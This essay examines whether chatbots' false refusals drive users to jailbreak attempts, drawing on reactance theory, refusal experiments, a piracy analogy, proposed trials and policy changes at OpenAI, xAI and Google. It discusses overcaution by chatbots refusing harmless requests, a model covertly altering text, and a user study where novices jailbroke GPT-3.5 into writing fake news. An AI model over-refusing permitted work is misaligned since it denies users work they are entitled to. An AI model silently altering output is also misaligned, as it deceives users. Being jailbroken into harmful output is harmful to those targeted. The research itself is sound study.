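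Brehm thought people would feel a stronger urge to regain a freedom the more they valued it, the more of their comparable freedoms were at stake, and the more serious the threat was. He also thought that losing one freedom could seem to threaten others. A user who is refused a dirty joke may be only slightly annoyed, unless they take the refusal as a sign that the chatbot will also refuse to discuss contraception or help with a crime novel.

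It follows that a refusal that seems unfair should provoke more reactance than one that seems fair, because a user who accepts the reason has less cause to expect arbitrary refusals elsewhere. *Proscriptive Injunctions Can Elicit Greater Reactance and Lower Legitimacy Perceptions*, by Pavey, Churchill and Sparks, provides some indirect evidence for this. It reports five experiments, with students and members of the public, that compared telling people not to do something with telling them to do something. Prohibitions caused more reactance in all five, especially when they came from an authoritative source, apparently partly because people found them less legitimate. A plain refusal is not quite a prohibition, since the user can still write the joke or the love scene themselves, but it comes closer to one when the chatbot adds that nobody should be asking for it.

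Preachy refusals should therefore be worse than plain ones. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* points out that people can feel a threat to their freedom to hold an attitude as well as their freedom to act. A chatbot that declines to write a murder scene blocks one action, but if it adds that violent stories are harmful, it also pressures the user to change their opinion. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals tend to open apologetically and then turn to what is morally proper. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants imagined going against advice, for example by ordering a salty meal, and a chatbot commented on their choice. A blunt chatbot provoked more reactance than a polite one and made people less inclined to follow its advice. However, the chatbot didn't prevent the choice, so the experiment tested reactions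 to being told what to do, not to being refused.

The prediction for unexplained refusals is less clear. Without a reason, users can't tell how far a restriction extends, which should increase reactance, but a reason that lectures them may increase it too. A short factual reason should provoke less reactance than either a lecture or no reason.

Even strong reactance may not lead to a jailbreak. According to *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance*, a study of restaurant-goers during the pandemic, people value a freedom more when it is threatened, and they often respond by expressing negative feelings or doing the opposite of what someone wants. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* notes that they may also turn against the source of the threat. A user could get some satisfaction from insulting the chatbot, complaining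 on Reddit or upvoting somebody else's jailbreak. Brehm also thought that seeing another person exercise a freedom could help restore it. If so, a screenshot of DAN telling a dirty joke might satisfy some people who would otherwise try the prompt themselves.

The theory is hard to test because reactance can show itself in many ways. Early researchers thought they could only infer reactance from its effects, so almost any angry or defiant response could count as evidence for it. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* explains that later researchers measured it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. With such a measure, an experimenter can check whether a refusal made people angry before looking at what they did next.

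### Working around an obstacle

People also look for another way to get what they want when they don't feel that anyone has restricted them. If the nearest shop is shut, most people who need milk go to another one, and they needn't resent the shopkeeper to do so. On this account, whether a user tries a jailbreak depends on how much they still want the answer, how likely they think the jailbreak is to work, and how much effort it takes compared with using a search engine or another chatbot.

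*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes two exchanges from undergraduates' chat logs. One student asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why they were qualified for a job in a residential building. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications, and the student rewrote the request and carried on, having lost two turns. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book, but it couldn't see the images, and the student replied "dumbass" and left.

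Neither student was jailbreaking, because both had run into something ChatGPT couldn't do rather than a rule. Still, the student who persisted showed no sign of anger, and the angry one gave up. If users often behave like this, a high level of annoyance won't necessarily mean much jailbreaking. The paper also argues that students soon learned when to expect such replies. That should weaken reactance, because people who expect a refusal no longer think they have the freedom it would restrict, but expecting a refusal would also help them prepare a way around it.

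The two accounts make different predictions about what would change the number of jailbreak attempts:

| Change | If reactance is the cause | If people are working around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses more tactfully | Fewer attempts | Little change |
| The user gets the same answer elsewhere | Some people still try | Attempts mostly stop |
| The chatbot cites a technical limit instead of a rule | Fewer attempts | Little change, if a workaround seems equally likely to work |
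| Jailbreaking becomes harder | Angry users may keep trying | Fewer attempts |

Many cases probably involve both motives. A novelist may want the scene written and also resent being lectured, and either could be enough to make them search for a jailbreak prompt.

### Experiments on how chatbots refuse

Several experiments have varied how a chatbot refuses and measured how people feel about it. No known experiment has also counted how many people then tried again or attempted a jailbreak.

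*As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024) reports two studies of chatbot refusals, one on technical limitations and one on policy restrictions. Both compared brief refusals with refusals that gave facts, expressed an opinion or diverted the user to something else. Participants rated brief refusals as significantly more frustrating and less useful, and generally appreciated being diverted. This fits the prediction that unexplained refusals provoke reactance. But diverting users to something useful also makes the refusal less of an obstacle, so the result also fits the account that frustration comes from the obstacle itself.

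*Let Them Down Easy!* varied the user's purpose as well as the form of the refusal. Its 480 American participants asked a chatbot ready-made questions while playing roles, half of them harmless and half malicious. For example, a participant playing a medical student, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are ineffective, might ask how vaccines work. For some participants the chatbot answered the harmless roles and refused the malicious ones, and for the others it did the reverse. Participants rated their frustration and other reactions to 3,840 replies in total, on a scale from 1 to 7. Partial answers lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did.

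If unfairness increases reactance, refusals should have bothered the medical student more than the speechwriter, but participants reacted more negatively to refusals when they were playing a malicious role. The experiment was not a good test of the theory, so this result is weak evidence against it. All the questions looked innocent, and one was about the benefits of a balanced diet, so a refusal would have seemed silly in either role. Participants were also only pretending to want the answers, so a refusal took little freedom away from them, and the paper acknowledges that they may not have stayed in role.

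Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*, varied how often a chatbot refused. They showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with replies prepared in advance. Some answers were correct and some were false, and in most groups the chatbot also said that it was unable to answer either two or four of the questions. Half of the groups with refusals also got a reason, which was that the chatbot had found too little information or conflicting information. These were the average satisfaction ratings for the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5:

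| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly improved ratings when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the improvement was small and not statistically significant, so a company that refuses often probably can't make up for it by giving reasons. Unexplained refusals scored about the same at both frequencies, perhaps because their ratings were so close to 1 that they had little room to fall. Participants preferred even the false answers to refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

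On the other hand, the refusals didn't make people less satisfied with the chatbot's other answers. Averaged over all 18 replies, satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained ones. On Brehm's theory, a refusal should seem to threaten other freedoms too, but here people were mostly dissatisfied only with the reply that refused. However, the chatbot was admitting ignorance, which is very different from citing a rule, and the participants hadn't chosen the questions. They might have minded more if a chatbot had lectured them about a story of their own.

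Annoyance may also fade. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals rated the effects of refusals in conversations about mental health. On average, they rated the long-term psychological effects as more positive than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal, so many respondents were imagining the effects. If annoyance does fade, ratings collected seconds after a refusal will make it seem longer-lasting than it is.

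In *Let Them Down Easy!* and in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants could only rate a refusal, so neither experiment can show whether an annoyed user would rephrase the question, look for a jailbreak prompt or close the window. *Let Them Down Easy!* came closest by asking how likely people were to continue using the chatbot, and flat refusals lowered that likelihood the most. This suggests that some annoyed users would leave and so not go on to jailbreak the chatbot.

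The best evidence of behaviour is still observational. Deshmukh and colleagues found in chat logs that users were more likely to repeat a message after a refusal. The refusals were not randomly assigned, so the users who received them may already have been more persistent.

### What an attempt costs

An annoyed user is more likely to try a jailbreak if it looks easy. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how easy jailbreaking was for 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10. The researchers classed them as novices and the other half as experts. They asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, and explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

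Novices often succeeded without training, though experts tended to get more detailed answers and some novices failed every time. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. The success rates are out of date because GPT-3.5 is an old model, and even GPT-4 resisted jailbreak prompts much better in the paper's other tests.

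Success took persistence. The researchers later reused 766 failed attempts from the experiment, more than eight per participant. Someone who only wanted a gory scene, with no researcher asking them to keep going, might well have stopped sooner or gone to another chatbot. Afterwards, 33 participants said they were astonished that people could manipulate a seemingly secure model. Many annoyed users may assume a jailbreak would be too hard and not try one until a friend or a forum shows them otherwise.

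Yu and colleagues told participants to jailbreak the model, so the experiment can't show why people do it on their own, but it helps in interpreting the order of events in chat logs. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the fake news story directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Yu and colleagues think the experts skipped this step because they knew ChatGPT's restrictions better. That makes it more plausible that some of the jailbreak prompts at the start of Deshmukh and colleagues' chains were delayed responses to earlier refusals.

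### What happened when a network left iTunes

Piracy, which came up as a comparison in Altman's 2023 interview, is useful evidence because researchers have measured what people did when the legal supply changed. In 2007, the American television network NBC disagreed with Apple over prices, and on 1 December its older shows disappeared from the iTunes store. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared illegal downloads of these shows in the two weeks before and after with illegal downloads of shows from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on sale. The comparison allowed for anything that affected piracy of all four networks. The data covered 5,200 episodes and came from Mininova, then the most popular website of its kind.

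They estimate that the removal increased piracy of NBC's shows by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day. That is nearly twice as many episodes as people had been buying on iTunes. Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon didn't change, so people who could no longer buy downloads don't seem to have seen DVDs as a substitute.

NBC's shows returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy then fell by less than it had risen after they were removed, and the fall was not statistically significant, though the start of a new television season made the effect harder to measure. The evidence that withdrawing lawful supply increases piracy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that restoring it reduces piracy. Reducing a chatbot's false refusals would be like restoring lawful supply.

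Danaher and colleagues suggest that people have to learn how to pirate and perhaps overcome some moral qualms, but that each download after that is easy. This would explain why people pirated more than they had been buying, and why many may have continued once the shows were back on sale. Jailbreaking could work the same way. A user who finds a jailbreak prompt after a false refusal can reuse it, including for requests the chatbot is right to refuse. Correcting false refusals would then do more to stop new users from learning to jailbreak than to change the habits of those who already know how.

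The figures also suggest that most piracy had another cause. If 48,000 extra downloads a day were an 11.4% increase, people were already pirating NBC's shows about 420,000 times a day while the shows were on sale. Many of them presumably didn't want to pay, but that motive matters less with a free chatbot.

More importantly, the comparison fails for people who want forbidden material. A pirated episode is much the same as one from iTunes, so a legal store can offer most pirates what they want. A chatbot company can likewise give the novelist a gory scene, but no responsible provider will supply a workable plan for a fraud. At best, the NBC figures indicate how frustrated users with harmless requests might behave.

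### A decisive experiment

A chatbot company could test whether false refusals cause jailbreaking by correcting them for some users before others. Independent raters would first collect requests that the current model refuses although the company's rules allow them. Engineers would then prepare a version that answers these requests but still refuses everything the rules forbid. If the new version also became laxer about forbidden requests, nobody could tell which change had affected jailbreaking.

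The company would assign the new version to a random half of its users for several months, while the rest kept the existing one. Nobody would get worse service than before, so the experiment would avoid the ethical problem of refusing harmless requests on purpose. The main outcome would be the share of users in each group who attempted a jailbreak. Raters who didn't know which version a user had would separate jailbreaks from repeated messages and honest clarifications. They would also note whether each jailbreak was for something the rules allow, since a user who learned the habit from false refusals may later use it for forbidden requests.

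The analysis would have to compare everyone in each group, not only the people who had met a refusal. In the group with the corrected version, those people would mostly be asking for forbidden things, and they may be keener on jailbreaking anyway. The company should also record who stopped using the chatbot and ask a sample of them whether they had moved to another one. New users need a separate analysis because most of them won't yet have learned to jailbreak.

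The trial would have to be large. In WildChat, at most 0.6% of users tried any of the seven best-known jailbreak prompts. At that rate, the company would need about 36,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate. That is a small number for a major provider but far more than most universities could recruit.

Two further groups could help to distinguish reactance from working around an obstacle. The first would get the same false refusals as before, but with a brief, polite reason and no moral judgement. If this group attempted fewer jailbreaks, it would mean that the manner of refusing matters in itself. The second would get the ordinary refusal with a link to a page that answered the question. People who only wanted the answer would then have no use for a jailbreak, so anyone who still attempted one would probably be acting out of resentment or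 for fun.

University researchers could run a smaller version in a laboratory. They would ask people to write a short story with a chatbot, which would refuse to write one harmless scene for a random half of them. Everyone could respond however they liked. Unlike Yu and colleagues, the researchers wouldn't mention jailbreaking, and they would pay people the same whether or not they finished the scene. About 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in jailbreaking attempts from 10% to 20%. Participants might behave better than usual because they knew researchers would read their messages, so the experiment would be more useful for comparing the groups than for estimating how common jailbreaking is.

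Neither version would fully test the claim that shared annoyance sustains jailbreaking communities. Users in both groups would read the same forums, and a person whose chatbot had stopped refusing harmless requests could still copy a prompt from someone whose chatbot hadn't. To test the claim fully, a company would have to correct false refusals for whole countries or language communities and see whether people there posted and copied fewer jailbreak prompts.

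## What happened when companies loosened or tightened restrictions

Companies often change their restrictions, though seldom to learn about jailbreaking. Since early 2025, OpenAI has rewritten the rules for its models, moved towards partial answers, and promised erotica for adults before shelving the plan. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok looser rules than ChatGPT's, and in August 2026 users complained that Google had tightened the filters on its chatbot, Gemini. Researchers could treat such changes as natural experiments, looking for the effects of changes they didn't control. They would need to know how often people attempted jailbreaks before and after each change, and how large a difference to expect.

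### A simple model of demand

Suppose people attempt a jailbreak only after a false refusal, after a justified refusal, or for play. The number of attempts is then:

attempts = (false refusals × chance that a false refusal provokes an attempt) + (justified refusals × chance that a justified refusal provokes an attempt) + attempts for play

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot makes 2,000 false refusals in a week, and one in ten provokes a jailbreak attempt, which gives 200 attempts. It also makes 500 justified refusals, and one in five provokes an attempt, which gives 100. People make another 100 attempts for fun, so the total is 400. If the company halves the number of false refusals, the total falls to 300, a drop of a quarter. If it corrects every false refusal, 200 attempts remain.

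| Change (all numbers invented) | After false refusals | After justified refusals | For play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Half as many false refusals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Half as many false refusals, but justified ones provoke attempts twice as often | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Half as many refusals of both kinds | 100 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

The benefit of a more permissive chatbot can disappear if users respond by pushing harder for whatever it still refuses, as in the 400-attempt case with fewer false refusals. Halving both kinds of refusal gives the lowest total, but the chatbot then answers 250 forbidden requests a week that it used to refuse. A chatbot that refused nothing would have no jailbreaks, so a fall in attempts is an improvement only if the chatbot still refuses what it should.

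The model leaves out habit. If someone learns to jailbreak after a false refusal and later does it for fun, the later attempt counts as play. Correcting false refusals could therefore eventually reduce play as well.

Grosse and Ebert's survey can't supply real numbers for the model. It doesn't show how many of the 109 people who chose fun or exploration but not information were players, because a chatbot can also wrongly refuse a request made for entertainment. For example, someone who wanted a rude limerick for a birthday card would have had no reason to try a jailbreak if the chatbot had written it. The survey also counted people rather than attempts, and one keen player can make more attempts than many frustrated users combined.

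### Whether refusals have become rarer

In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom". The model may discuss any idea as long as it doesn't cause significant harm, but it should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets. This is close to the control Altman had in mind in 2023.

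The revised Model Spec divides problematic content into three tiers, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It prohibits only sexual content involving minors. It restricts sensitive personal data and information that could help someone do harm. Erotica and gore fall in the third tier, sensitive content, which a model may produce in appropriate contexts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*, quoting Ars Technica, adds that the model may do so without warnings and that OpenAI had been exploring the idea since May 2024.

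This should have satisfied the novelist with the gory scene, as long as ChatGPT followed the new policy. If ChatGPT keeps refusing a scene that OpenAI now allows, a justified refusal becomes a false one, and the number of false refusals rises although users see no difference. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, and attributed most of the improvement to better training rather than to the new policies. The test covered every principle in the document, including accuracy and style, so the result doesn't show how many false refusals went away.

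*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly measured refusals directly between July and September 2025. Every two weeks, its system, AI Watchman, asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, most of which come from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects. The text is public and its licence lets anyone copy it, so almost any refusal is a mistake. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests on average, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, refused 1.2%.

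Most of that fall, which is more than two thirds, may have nothing to do with safety. The length of the text was cited in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. But length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 called the page on China's persecution of the Uyghurs too long and complex to repeat, and also described it as sensitive, yet it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases. Policy refusals could therefore have fallen by anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

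GPT-5 also refuses differently. OpenAI had announced fewer explicit refusals, as part of a move away from either complying or declining completely. When Dai and colleagues asked it to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, it declined because the allegations could be defamatory and offered a neutral overview. They counted this as a refusal, but not replies in which a model changed or removed part of the text without admitting it, which they consider deceptive. A user who doesn't notice such a change has no reason to try a jailbreak. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* reacted mildly to partial answers, but a user who discovers a hidden cut may well be angrier than one who was openly refused.

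A new model doesn't necessarily change the filters around it. Dai and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation filter, which they believe ChatGPT applies to its conversations. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, twice GPT-5's refusal rate, and its behaviour stayed constant throughout. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags. The filter flagged descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter.

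AI Watchman asks chatbots to recite encyclopaedia pages, which people rarely do, and it doesn't test the explicit stories that probably drew most of the refusals in Deshmukh and colleagues' study. But it does show that the average refusal rate can fall while refusals on a single topic rise. GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the two weeks to 1 September 2025, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals of abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, because it began refusing two of them. GPT-4.1 reached 30% on the abortion pages a week later.

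To rule out chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page on abortion another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It never refused a page about skilled workers. OpenAI had not announced any policy change on abortion. A Texas bill against abortion medication was in the news that week, but Dai and colleagues stress that any connection is speculation.

Sudden changes like these would make better natural experiments than a new rulebook, because they affect one model and one topic at a known time. With chat logs from August and September 2025, researchers could compare how often people tried to jailbreak GPT-4.1 when asking about Israel before and after the change. They could look at similar questions to GPT-5 to see how much the news alone had changed what people asked. Danaher and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their study of piracy.

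### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI came close to loosening restrictions on a much larger scale. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica for verified adults from December. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users" who had no mental health problems. Altman was in effect admitting that ChatGPT had been refusing many people for reasons that didn't apply to them. He made the promise while OpenAI was under scrutiny for how ChatGPT affects users, as Nolan (2025) points out in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

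The adult mode did not launch in December, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported that OpenAI had postponed it a second time to work on more urgent upgrades. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's “Adult Mode”*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the mode would produce only text, to keep sexual images of real people off the platform. OpenAI's age-estimation software was also mistaking minors for adults 12% of the time.

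In late March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

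If adult mode had launched, it would have removed what is probably the largest group of disputed refusals. People used erotic jailbreak prompts heavily in WildChat, so attempts could plausibly have fallen sharply, though not to zero. People who wanted explicit images would still have had a reason to jailbreak. Some adults would have refused to prove their age to a company that stores their sexual fantasies, and the software would have misclassified others as minors. OpenAI could have caught more of the 12% by having the software classify more users as minors, but more adults would then have met false refusals, which must be especially irritating when the cause is being mistaken for a child.

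The episode may still be useful for testing whether reactance leads people to jailbreak. When OpenAI shelved the plan, ChatGPT went on refusing the same requests as before, but users who had expected erotica within weeks learned that they wouldn't get it. If reactance was a motive, attempts to get erotica should have risen after the announcement. They should not have risen if users were only trying to get around the refusals, since those hadn't changed.

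But attempts could rise in the same way without any resentment if some people stopped jailbreaking in October, thinking they would soon have no need to, and started again in March. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to check whether attempts fell after Altman's promise and whether they later rose above their level from before it. A rise well above that level would suggest anger, but if attempts only returned to it, that would suggest people had only been waiting.

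### Grok and the cost of loosening

Grok has a "Spicy" mode and is known for having looser safeguards than ChatGPT. According to Thubron, users flooded X with images in which Grok had undressed people, some of them minors. The scandal led to bans in some regions and threats of legal action, and forced xAI to make changes. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok generated illegal child sexual abuse material when users prompted it to, and that people could still create sexualised images of others without their consent after xAI issued a safety patch. Tangermann writes that lawyers for three teenagers sued xAI, accusing it of fostering an environment where such material could spread.

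Much of this abuse seems to have required no jailbreak, because Grok did what people asked. A researcher who counted only jailbreaks might have concluded that Grok's looser rules were working well. Counts of jailbreak attempts don't measure the harm to the people in the photographs.

The patch would have made such a count even harder to interpret. If it stopped the plainest requests, people who still wanted the images would have had to reword them, and jailbreak attempts would have increased. That increase would have been a sign of improvement, since each attempt replaced a request that Grok used to fulfil at once. X evidently didn't expect permissive rules to end jailbreaking, since its new terms prohibited the practice.

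Grok is also a poor test of whether correcting false refusals reduces demand. xAI allowed harmless and harmful requests at the same time, so nobody could attribute a change in jailbreak attempts to either one alone. People who wanted sexual images also had good reason to move to Grok, which could have reduced jailbreaking on ChatGPT without changing what anyone wanted. Something similar probably happened on the chat website that Zheng and colleagues studied.

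Grok's troubles frightened OpenAI's investors and contributed to the end of adult mode, according to Axios. Adults who wanted a harmless love scene in plain text kept getting refusals, partly because Grok had complied with plainly abusive requests.

### Complaints about Gemini

Google may have tightened Gemini's restrictions. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes complaints about an update to the Gemini app around 26 August 2026. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users wrote on Google's support forum that the app had begun to block stories containing blood or injury, and that mentioning blood could bring up a crisis helpline number. One user couldn't get an answer about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, because the app treated the question as a security risk.

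The AI Downside is an unsigned blog that exists to document what is wrong with AI, and this article is careless in places. It dates the same forum post to both 9 August and 9 September, which is after the article was published. The complaints are plausible, but they come from people annoyed enough to post on a forum, so they can't show how often Gemini refused harmless requests before or after the update.

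The most concrete figure is the app's rating in Google's Play Store, which reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The blog takes this from MWM, a website that tracks apps. The drop suggests that many people disliked something about the update, though angry users are more likely than contented ones to leave a review, and an update can annoy people in many ways.

A user who ran 26 tests argued that Gemini's filters blocked harmless writing but let explicit drawings through. If so, the update increased false refusals without a matching increase in justified ones. That would make the update useful to researchers, because it is almost the reverse of the correction a proper trial would make. In the invented example, doubling false refusals would raise weekly attempts from 400 to 600. As with piracy, the effect of a loss may be easier to detect than that of a restoration.

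Bad reviews don't show that users tried jailbreaks, however, and people who complain, cancel a subscription or move to ChatGPT may be less likely to try one. After ChatGPT's restrictions apparently tightened in June 2023, users' messages in WildChat became neither more nor less toxic, which gives some reason to expect little change in jailbreaking. Toxic wording is only a crude sign of jailbreaking, so this is weak evidence at most.

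Google's website for developers, AI Studio, could provide a cleaner comparison. It has safety settings that the app lacks, and some developers complained that it deleted replies even when they had chosen "Block none". If the fault affected only some accounts, Google could check whether those developers tried more jailbreaks than others with the same setting. Under Brehm's theory, they should have resented the deletions more than app users would, because Google had officially given them a freedom that app users never had.

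### Checking who is asking

Under adult mode, what ChatGPT could write would have depended on the user's age. A company can also set restrictions by occupation, letting vetted security professionals ask about attacks on computer systems that its chatbot won't discuss with anyone else. Vetting helps when the company can't tell from the text alone whether a user is a defender or an attacker, and it avoids loosening the rules for everyone at once.

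Vetting should reduce false refusals for the people the company admits while keeping justified refusals for everyone else. If the company admitted applicants in random order, it could compare jailbreak attempts by people who had just gained access with attempts by those still waiting. Comparing the same people before and after admission would be less convincing, because professionals probably apply when a project requires access and may have been making unusually many attempts just before.

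Even a clear result might not apply to everyday jailbreaking. A person who wants to know whether their partner is gaslighting them has no professional credential, and neither does somebody writing a first crime novel. Others would qualify but would rather paste in a jailbreak prompt than prove their identity. A vetted account would also be valuable to a criminal, so the company would have to monitor for stolen and borrowed ones.

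A company can also change the consequences of an attempt. ChatGPT already refused to produce child sexual abuse material, and in November 2026 OpenAI introduced measures against people who ask for it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, these users see a warning that directs them to specialist support, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* disagrees about the suspension, citing OpenAI's help pages, which provide for it only in some cases and set no standard period.

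These measures should make a justified refusal less likely to lead to another attempt, without affecting the novelist. An innocent person may occasionally lose an account. They can appeal, but they don't automatically get the account back during the appeal. For now the measures apply to personal accounts on the web and phones, not to business accounts or the desktop apps. OpenAI could compare how often people try again where the measures apply and where they don't, if it accounted for people switching to the desktop app. Fewer repeated attempts where the measures apply would show that the threat of losing an account deters people who want forbidden material. That would show nothing about frustration, but it would help a company estimate how many of its jailbreak attempts come from people whom no acceptable policy change could satisfy.

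### What the size of a forum can show

The membership of r/ChatGPTJailbreak is one rough measure of demand over several years. Shen and colleagues reported it in their 2023 study of jailbreak prompts (as 12,800 in one place and 13,500 in another), and PiunikaWeb reported it when Reddit closed the forum. ChatGPT's audience grew enormously between the two reports, so the membership needs to be compared with the number of people using the chatbot.

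| | Mid-2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 12,800 | 229,000 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users (approximate) | 100 million | 800 million |
| Members per million weekly users | 128 | 286 |

Relative to ChatGPT's audience, the forum more than doubled in size, but this result depends heavily on the round numbers used for that audience. If only 50 million people were using ChatGPT each week in mid-2023, the forum already had 256 members per million users, and there was almost no increase. A doubling would seem to count against the idea that looser rules reduce jailbreaking, since OpenAI had revised its Model Spec and released GPT-5 by the end of the period.

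Membership is also cumulative, so the total can keep climbing even as interest fades. Sherwood News' *Subpar* describes this happening on r/ChatGPT, the general forum, which reached 2.8 million members even though new members were joining more slowly and daily comments had already peaked at 5,800.

The rate at which people joined is more informative than the number of members. r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained about 2,100 members a month in its first six months, or 21 a month for every million weekly ChatGPT users. Over the next two and a half years it gained about 216,000, or 7,200 a month. If ChatGPT's audience grew steadily from 100 million to 800 million over that period, it averaged 450 million, and the forum gained 16 members a month per million users. Relative to ChatGPT's audience, demand therefore rose when measured by total members but fell when measured by new ones. If the audience in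 mid-2023 was smaller than 100 million, the fall was steeper.

Neither calculation measures jailbreak attempts. A member may have joined to read one post, and a person who jailbreaks ChatGPT every night may never have opened Reddit. Some members may have been more interested in Gemini or Grok, whose users the calculation leaves out. Nobody can extend the series past the subreddit's ban. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so a forum of the same relative size as r/ChatGPTJailbreak in its last month would have about 343,000 members, but they could now be spread across any number of private servers.

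If demand for jailbreaks per user did rise, one explanation is that users turned to whatever the chatbot still refused. People who no longer needed a jailbreak for a political joke may have started asking for something stronger, and those who enjoy getting around refusals may have concentrated on the ones that remained. The other explanation is that demand would have grown even more if OpenAI had not loosened its rules. Jailbreaking became better known over those years, and people who read about it may want to try it regardless of what ChatGPT refuses.

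Both explanations assume that ChatGPT became much more permissive, which is doubtful. The measured fall in refusals of Wikipedia text may be close to zero after accounting for length, ChatGPT still restricted erotica in September 2026, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT stricter because of mental health concerns. The forum may have grown mainly while the most common disputed refusals hardly changed.

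Chat logs from 2023 and 2025 could help decide between the two explanations. Raters would judge the request in each jailbreak attempt against OpenAI's current rules, applying them to both years so that a policy change couldn't affect how a request was classified. If demand moves to whatever ChatGPT still refuses, attempts to get forbidden material should have become more common per user as attempts involving harmless requests became rarer. If loosening only removed some of the demand, attempts involving harmless requests should have fallen while the rest stayed about level. The forum's posts would be a poorer source because many shared jailbreak prompts leave the request for the user to fill in.
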